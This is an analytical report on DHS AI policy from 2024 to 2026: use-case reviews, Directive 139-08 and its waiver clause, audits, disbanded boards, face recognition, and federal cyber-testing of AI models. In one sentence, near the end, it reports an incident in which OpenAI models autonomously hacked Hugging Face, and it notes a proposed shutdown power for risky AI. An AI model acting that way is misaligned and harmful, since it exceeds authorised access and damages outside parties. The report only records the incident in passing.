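Of the 158, Hysen classified 39 as affecting rights or safety. DHS had put 29 of them into operation, and 24 of those already met OMB's minimum requirements. The other five got extensions of up to a year. They were a translation app for border officers, two tools for searching social media and other public sources, a body scanner, and a program that picks out faces in video evidence. DHS was already using these five on the public but still needed information from the suppliers about the data behind them, their accuracy and how to monitor them.

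Fourteen of the 29 involved face recognition or face capture. DHS had already reviewed them under Directive 026-11, its 2023 policy on the technology, so this part of the review was the closest to Silvers's duties.

The hardest judgments were about which uses of AI affected rights or safety. OMB presumed that those in law enforcement, travel and immigration did, but a Chief AI Officer could decide otherwise after looking at how a system worked in practice. Hysen did so for 27 uses. One was the network of surveillance towers along the border, whose AI distinguishes people from objects of a similar shape. An agent looks at every alert before anyone acts, so Hysen concluded that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. He said he would change his mind if the towers began predicting who was a smuggler, or sent agents out automatically. He still told Customs and Border Protection to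 apply the safeguards to the towers because of public interest.

ICE's Hurricane Score estimates the risk that a person released from immigration detention under electronic monitoring will stop complying. ICE officers consider it along with other information, and Hysen classified it as affecting rights. The review found that ICE had not tested the algorithm enough for bias. Hysen's team then helped ICE compare its scores with what people had done, and concluded that accuracy did not differ meaningfully by age, gender or country of origin.

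The review was most useful here because it found a fault in a working system and led to a test. But Hysen gave the conclusion without the numbers, so outsiders could not check whether the score wrongly labeled members of one group as high-risk more often than members of another. This can happen even when a score is equally accurate for both groups overall.

The other system, the Risk Classification Assessment, recommends certain detention decisions after an arrest. It has a more direct role in detention than the Hurricane Score, which makes no recommendation. Yet Hysen left it out of the inventory because it follows rules that people wrote and does not learn from data, which put it outside OMB's definition of AI. The system remained subject to the department's ordinary checks on technology and privacy, but the recommendation matters much more to the person in custody than the technique behind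 it.

### Directive 139-08

DHS issued Directive 139-08, its formal rule on acquiring and using AI, on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. The directive replaced Policy Statement 139-06 and came about five months after the deadline in that statement. Randolph Alles, the under secretary for management, signed it, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*.

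The directive prohibited DHS staff from:

- relying on AI output as the sole basis for a law enforcement action, a civil enforcement action or the denial of a government benefit;
- using AI to make or support decisions through "unlawful or improper consideration" of traits such as race, religion, nationality, disability and emotional state, or of predictions about future behaviour;
- improperly profiling, targeting or discriminating against people on those grounds;
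- using AI for unlawful or improper large-scale monitoring or tracking;
- giving department data or AI output to outsiders for uses that break the law or government policy;
- using AI in any other way that breaks the law or government policy.

Some of this improved on the 2023 rules. The earlier ban on acting solely on a face match now covered every kind of AI and extended to benefits. As summarized in CDO Magazine's *6 AI Uses Prohibited for Homeland Security Employees* (2025), the ban on targeting people in retaliation for exercising constitutional rights is also no longer limited by the word "solely". The directive also applied to the department's intelligence offices and national security systems, which DHS had left out of its public inventory.

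The qualifying words still greatly narrowed the prohibitions. An officer who relied heavily on an AI result could comply by pointing to one other reason. The clause on predicting behaviour did not necessarily rule out the Hurricane Score, which makes such predictions, because the clause covers only "unlawful or improper" consideration and DHS had approved the score a few weeks earlier. The last two prohibitions mostly required staff to obey rules that already bound them.

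The rest of the directive covered procedure, including how to buy, test and operate AI and report incidents. According to *DHS Releases Directive on AI Use & Acquisition* (Edwards, 2025), contracts should cover testing, risk management, transparency, and who owns and manages the data. The Chief AI Officer was to lead oversight and set deployment priorities. The chief information officer was to set data standards and make sure systems met cybersecurity requirements. Hysen had held both posts, so the directive largely wrote down a division of work that already existed.

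### What the auditors found

GAO published the first of two audits in February 2024, a month before the Roadmap. It examined the department's use of AI for cybersecurity, starting with the 2022 inventory of 21 AI uses. Only two concerned cybersecurity, and one, a threat-modelling tool called Automated Scoring and Feedback, turned out not to be AI. DHS admitted that it did not check whether the systems its components reported were AI. Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024) quotes GAO as saying the error raised questions about "the overall reliability" of the inventory.

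That left one tool to assess, Automated PII Detection. It checks the cyber threat reports that CISA receives from outside partners for personal information, so that the agency does not share that information unnecessarily. GAO measured CISA's management of the tool against 11 practices from its own framework for accountable AI. CISA fully met four, including human supervision, and partly met five. Although it had first developed the tool in 2015, it had not taken the basic steps of documenting where the development data came from or assessing whether they were reliable.

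GAO made eight recommendations, seven of them to CISA. DHS agreed with all eight and carried them out between September 2024 and January 2025. Each component now had an inventory manager responsible for checking its entries, and CISA tracked the tool's detections and false alarms on a dashboard. The audit was too narrow to support conclusions about AI at DHS in general, but it led DHS to fix specific faults within a year.

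The department's inspector general released his broader audit on 30 January 2025. He credited DHS for its policies, Chief AI Officer and working groups, but made 20 recommendations. Besides the missing companion plan to the 2020 AI strategy, he found that DHS had failed to report progress adequately, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). The policy office was responsible for checking that progress, so this failing was at least partly on Silvers's side of the department.

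The inspector general was most worried about the offices that were supposed to catch abuses. The Privacy Office had no formal way to identify and track the compliance reviews that programmes needed, and several reviews were incomplete in 2024, including some on generative AI. The civil rights office had drafted a framework for assessing AI risks but had not finished it. Both offices were short of resources, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. Hysen's review of rights and safety depended on three headquarters offices, including these two.

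DHS also fell short in reporting its AI uses to the public. It had documented 13 of them at least a year late, Biometric Update reported. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports from the same audit that DHS had initially left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including ICE's facial recognition system. The inspector general also found little evidence for the department's statements that its AI met federal requirements.

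Some of these findings concern years before Hysen reviewed the whole inventory, and the December 2024 list was a clear improvement, but the review does not resolve all of them. Hysen had written that DHS was "exceeding government-wide standards" on transparency and accountability, but he was describing a process he ran. The inspector general, who was independent, wanted a formal way to validate the data, and one thorough review under a December deadline could not replace that.

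Two recommendations were for groups that had existed since 2023. The AI Task Force was to update the strategy. The AI Policy Working Group, which Silvers helped found, was to develop the risk management framework that DHS had promised in Policy Statement 139-06 but still did not have. DHS agreed with all 20 recommendations, but Trump had taken office ten days before the audit was published, so most of the work of implementing them fell to his appointees.

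## What became of the work after the order was rescinded, January 2025 to December 2026

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with many other Biden measures. DHS no longer had a presidential instruction to collect yearly risk assessments for each infrastructure sector or to test how companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. The White House process for making the infrastructure guidelines mandatory also lost its basis.

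The revocation did not by itself cancel the department's own rules. A DHS directive rests on the secretary's authority to run the department, so it stays in force until DHS changes it. Directive 026-11, on face recognition, was also older than the order.

On 23 January Trump signed a second order, number 14179. According to the text on CustomsMobile, he told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review every policy, directive and regulation that agencies had adopted under Biden's order, and to identify any that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance". The agency responsible would then suspend, revise or rescind these, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Trump also gave the White House budget office, OMB, 60 days to revise the memorandum behind Hysen's review of AI that affected rights or safety. OMB published its new guidance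 in April, shortly after the deadline.

The White House does not appear to have published a list of the DHS actions its reviewers objected to, so it is hard to say which later changes came from the review. Several of the largest changes had other causes, including staff cuts, a spending act and a general drive to shrink the government.

### The two boards

Also on 20 January, Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman dismissed every member of the department's advisory committees with immediate effect. He cited a "commitment to eliminating the misuse of resources", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. The dismissals emptied the AI Safety and Security Board and the Cyber Safety Review Board, which Silvers had chaired.

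The cyber board's members were volunteers, so saving money was a weak reason for dismissing them. Huffman also stopped the board's unfinished investigation of Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American telephone companies that investigators had linked to the Chinese government. In Arlington, Silvers had been more worried about China's presence in American networks than about AI. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reported that some observers had considered the board one of the few bright spots at CISA. It had no power to regulate or punish anyone, but its harsh report on a breach at Microsoft had led to major changes at the company.

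Huffman's reference to "future committee activities" left open the possibility that committees would return with new members. DHS ruled that out for the AI board on 12 March 2025, when it announced that it would terminate the board and seven other advisory bodies. It was responding to a February order from Trump that told officials to find "unnecessary governmental entities". The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's list of terminated bodies does not include the cyber board, so DHS seems to have removed that board's members without formally abolishing it.

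The notice that ended the AI board also ended the department's outside committee on data privacy and the council through which officials consulted infrastructure companies, so DHS lost advice from critics of its AI as well as from companies that sell AI. Losing the board probably mattered less than losing the other two groups. The board was purely advisory and had already delivered its main product, a voluntary framework that companies can still follow. Ending it also removed the grounds for the complaint that AI developers were advising the government on their own industry.

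### Departures and the AI Corps

Silvers left with the Biden administration, and Hysen left in January 2025. David Larrimore, the chief technology officer, took over the department's AI work and led a combined team of about 150 employees and contractors. He had helped create the AI Corps and had led the development of DHSChat. His last day was 25 April, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Homeland Security CTO announces departure*. Within about three months of the inauguration, DHS had lost Hysen and Larrimore, the two officials who knew its AI programme best.

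Nextgov/FCW cited an April report by Federal News Network that the department, now under Secretary Kristi Noem, was looking to cut the AI Corps. Michael Boyce, the corps' first director, also left. He said that staff resigned and that DHS fired none of them while he was there. His account is compatible with the reported plan, since people with other job offers often leave before they can be fired.

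The Corps has very probably ceased to exist as a team, but DHS has not said so publicly. In March 2026, FedScoop wrote in *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group* that reports suggested the Corps had disbanded and DHS had reassigned the remaining members. DHS did not answer FedScoop's questions about it. Antoine McCord, chief information officer since March 2025, then reorganised the office that had housed the Corps. In June 2026 a spokesperson said the aim was to streamline operations, but the department did not respond to later requests for details, according to *DHS CIO Antoine McCord to exit agency* (Wilkinson, 2026). By August McCord was preparing to leave.

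The Corps's design survived in one part of the department, the Secret Service. Chris Kraft, who had led the Corps, became the agency's chief information officer and Chief AI Officer, and in early 2026 began recruiting an initial team of ten AI specialists who would move between projects, as members of the Corps had. Kraft told FedScoop that the new team would be "similar to what we had" at headquarters. He thought specialists inside an operating agency would be closer to its work than a visiting team. In Nextgov/FCW's *Secret Service is embedding AI experts across the agency*, he also argued for employing experts directly "instead of just contracting for that capability".

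Kraft's argument is sensible for the Secret Service, which already uses AI to read licence plates in poor-quality video and hopes to do more with it to identify counterfeit money. It does not help agencies that cannot recruit their own specialists. The AI Corps could send people wherever DHS needed them most, which ten specialists serving one agency of 8,000 cannot do. DHS has also been losing other technical staff. More than 800 IT managers left in 14 months, according to federal data cited by FedScoop.

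### Face recognition after Directive 026-11

Directive 026-11 was still on the department's website on 14 February 2025 and was removed shortly afterwards, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*. DHS has since marked the page as archived. Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* also reported the removal. Neither source reported that DHS had formally rescinded the directive, and removing it from the website did not by itself rescind it.

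Later evidence suggests that the directive no longer limits what DHS does, though it may still be formally in effect. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, WIRED reviewed records on Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app for immigration agents. WIRED found that DHS had approved the app after removing its department-wide limits on face recognition and dismantling its centralised privacy reviews.

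An agent using Mobile Fortify points a phone at someone's face, and the app displays an instruction either to contact ICE to detain the person or to let the person go. WIRED reported in February 2026 that ICE had used the app in the field 100,000 times and that the app could not verify who people were. The directive's reviews of new uses and its ban on acting solely on a match were meant for cases like this, where a mistaken match could lead directly to a wrongful detention.

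In March 2025, DHS had made large cuts to the offices that might have objected, its civil rights office and others that oversee its immigration work. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a department spokesperson, McLaughlin, said DHS was still committed to civil rights but had to "streamline oversight to remove roadblocks to enforcement". The inspector general had found in January that the civil rights office was already short of resources.

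### The revised Directive 139-08

DHS kept its more general AI rule, Directive 139-08, but rewrote parts of it. The revised directive took effect in September 2026, and the department released it the following month without an announcement. Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, found its scope and content mostly in line with the January 2025 version. The ban on improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals" remained, with minimal changes.

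The main differences were:

- The Chief AI Officer may waive any requirement in the directive, including the list of prohibited uses, if the waiver is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy.
- DHS removed or edited passages on equity, underserved communities and environmental sustainability.
- The chief privacy officer has to make sure that AI "complies" with privacy protections. Previously the duty was to ensure that it "does not erode" them.
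- DHS has to share its custom-built AI models, code and related data across the government, and publish AI code as open-source software.

A new system can comply with every existing privacy rule and still leave people with less privacy, because the rules may not anticipate what it does. The new wording of the privacy officer's duty removed the officer's grounds to object in such a case.

The waiver drew the strongest criticism. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He pointed out that the Chief AI Officer could lift a prohibition without an expiry date, without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, and without telling Congress or the public. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued that the requirement to stay consistent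 with the law would restrain nobody, because any competent official could write a justification that explained away the conflict.

The critics are right about the missing checks. The legal condition does limit waivers somewhat, because several of the prohibitions repeat existing law, which a waiver cannot override. But waivers matter most for the rules that go further than the law, and those rules were the main reason to have the directive. Requiring each waiver to be published with an end date would have met much of the objection and still allowed for emergencies.

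The same month, ICE signed a $125 million contract with Thomson Reuters Special Services for services that would make it possible to monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal or fraudulent behaviour before it happens. An ICE spokesperson told Wilkinson that the agency's use of "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, was subject to governance and reporting requirements. If the contractor used AI, ICE's own information office would assess whether that use was consistent with Directive 139-08.

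The reply commits ICE to checking itself and leaves open whether the contract involves AI. ICE may not need a waiver, because the directive bans only "improper" monitoring, as it did under Biden. The agency could argue that monitoring a million people is proper because it serves law enforcement.

Bowman was more positive about sharing code, which he said could make the department more transparent "if DHS follows through". He worried that one agency would reuse a model that another had tested for a different purpose, and rely on a privacy review that no longer applied. The department's recent record on transparency is poor. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued in October that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards.

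### CWMD and its recommendations

CWMD, which wrote the report on AI and weapons threats, lasted longer than the boards. In *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*, Talking Points Memo reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, was about to close the office. CWMD then had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors. It was vulnerable because its legal authorization had been due for renewal in 2023 and Senator Rand Paul had delayed it.

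Trump's budget for the 2026 fiscal year proposed dissolving CWMD and moving its programmes to other parts of DHS. In February 2026 Representative Ogles introduced the *Preserving Counterterrorism Capabilities Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill to extend the office's authorization. Congress instead used the department's spending act for the year to direct the changes that ended the office, according to *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). By May, DHS had dispersed the office's functions, money and staff. The manager of the office's training programme wrote on LinkedIn that her group had moved to FEMA.

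That account comes from a specialist blog. Some budget documents still mention the office, though they don't contradict its closure. AFCEA reported that a later budget proposed making CWMD a distinct office within CISA, but a budget is only a request to Congress. In July 2026 OMB (2026) still listed a research account in the office's name, with money available until 2028, but an account can keep its old title after the staff have moved. The work most likely continues in pieces, under a civil service coordinator. Mary Ellen Callahan had run the office as an assistant secretary, a rank that made it easier to get the attention of other agencies and of AI companies.

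No one is clearly responsible now for the 2024 recommendations on AI and CBRN threats. They were never binding, so nobody needed to repeal them, and DHS does not appear to have published which ones it carried out. Other agencies and companies can still use them, but the plan depended on one office persuading many others, so it was bound to be less effective once Congress broke up that office.

### New federal work on AI and security

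In 2026 the department's attention moved from weapons to hacking. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. On 7 May the Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, wrote to the new homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, that AI models would "rapidly surpass humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (Senate Democrats, 2026). He complained that the government lacked an effective plan for coordinating its response.

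Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gives DHS two main roles, the first of which is defensive. According to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the department had 30 days to issue binding directives, through CISA, to speed up the protection of civilian federal systems and expand the use of AI in defending them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) assigns this task to the secretary, in consultation with OMB and the national security adviser.

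The second role involves testing the AI models themselves. The secretaries of homeland security, the treasury and defense had to set up a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *White House Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says that the National Security Agency administers the tests and that the government can examine some models before their release. Companies take part voluntarily. Trump explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, according to K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026).

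Trump has gone further on testing than CWMD proposed in 2024, because the government now runs tests itself and DHS helps design them. But the tests cover cyber capabilities, so they do not replace the chemical and biological evaluations that CWMD recommended. Because the results are classified, outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the process works.

DHS has been firmer with other federal agencies than with AI developers. In October 2026 it ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, immediately. Its reasons included the transfer of data to servers in China and possible malware, according to *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026). The ban was more forceful than anything in Biden's infrastructure programme, but banning one product inside the government is also much simpler than creating a safety regime for private power companies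 and hospitals.

A bipartisan bill proposed in Congress would let DHS order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill's sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If the bill became law, DHS would need technical staff who could tell which powerful systems are dangerous, but it has lost many of the specialists it hired in 2024.

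### The policy office and Silvers since 2025

Trump nominated Robert Law to Silvers's former post. *Nomination of Hon. Sean Cairncross, Robert Law, James Percival, Kevin Rhodes* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2025) records the hearing. David Harvilicz became assistant secretary for cyber, infrastructure, risk and resilience policy, the job Iranga Kahangama had held. He came from the Energy Department's cybersecurity office and had co-founded Tranquility AI, whose software helps police and prosecutors with investigations.

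Harvilicz's official biography, DHS's *David M. Harvilicz* (2025), includes AI in his duties, which cover policies to "strategically position American dominance" in the technology through "innovative technological and regulatory frameworks". The policy office therefore still had an AI role in August 2025, though it emphasized competition more than Silvers had. The biography names no AI policy that the division had produced, and the June 2026 order assigned its main tasks to the secretary and CISA, much as under Biden.

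Silvers joined the law firm Ropes & Gray in May 2025 as co-head of its national security practice. He said he looked forward to advising clients on AI security, among other subjects (Ropes & Gray, 2025). He had founded and chaired the AI practice at another large firm before he became under secretary. His profile on the Ropes & Gray website describes him as "at the forefront of developing cybersecurity and AI security regulations" at DHS. That is a generous description of his AI work, because the department's AI guidance for infrastructure operators was voluntary.

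Silvers does not appear to have spoken publicly in any detail about the revocation, the waiver in Directive 139-08 or the department's newer uses of face recognition. The profile promotes a video in which he discusses the cybersecurity risks of the conflict with Iran. His firm's alert on the June 2026 order is a guide for clients, and there is no sign that he wrote it. His fullest public statements on AI are still those he made in Arlington and at State of the Net, when he was defending a programme he was helping to carry out.
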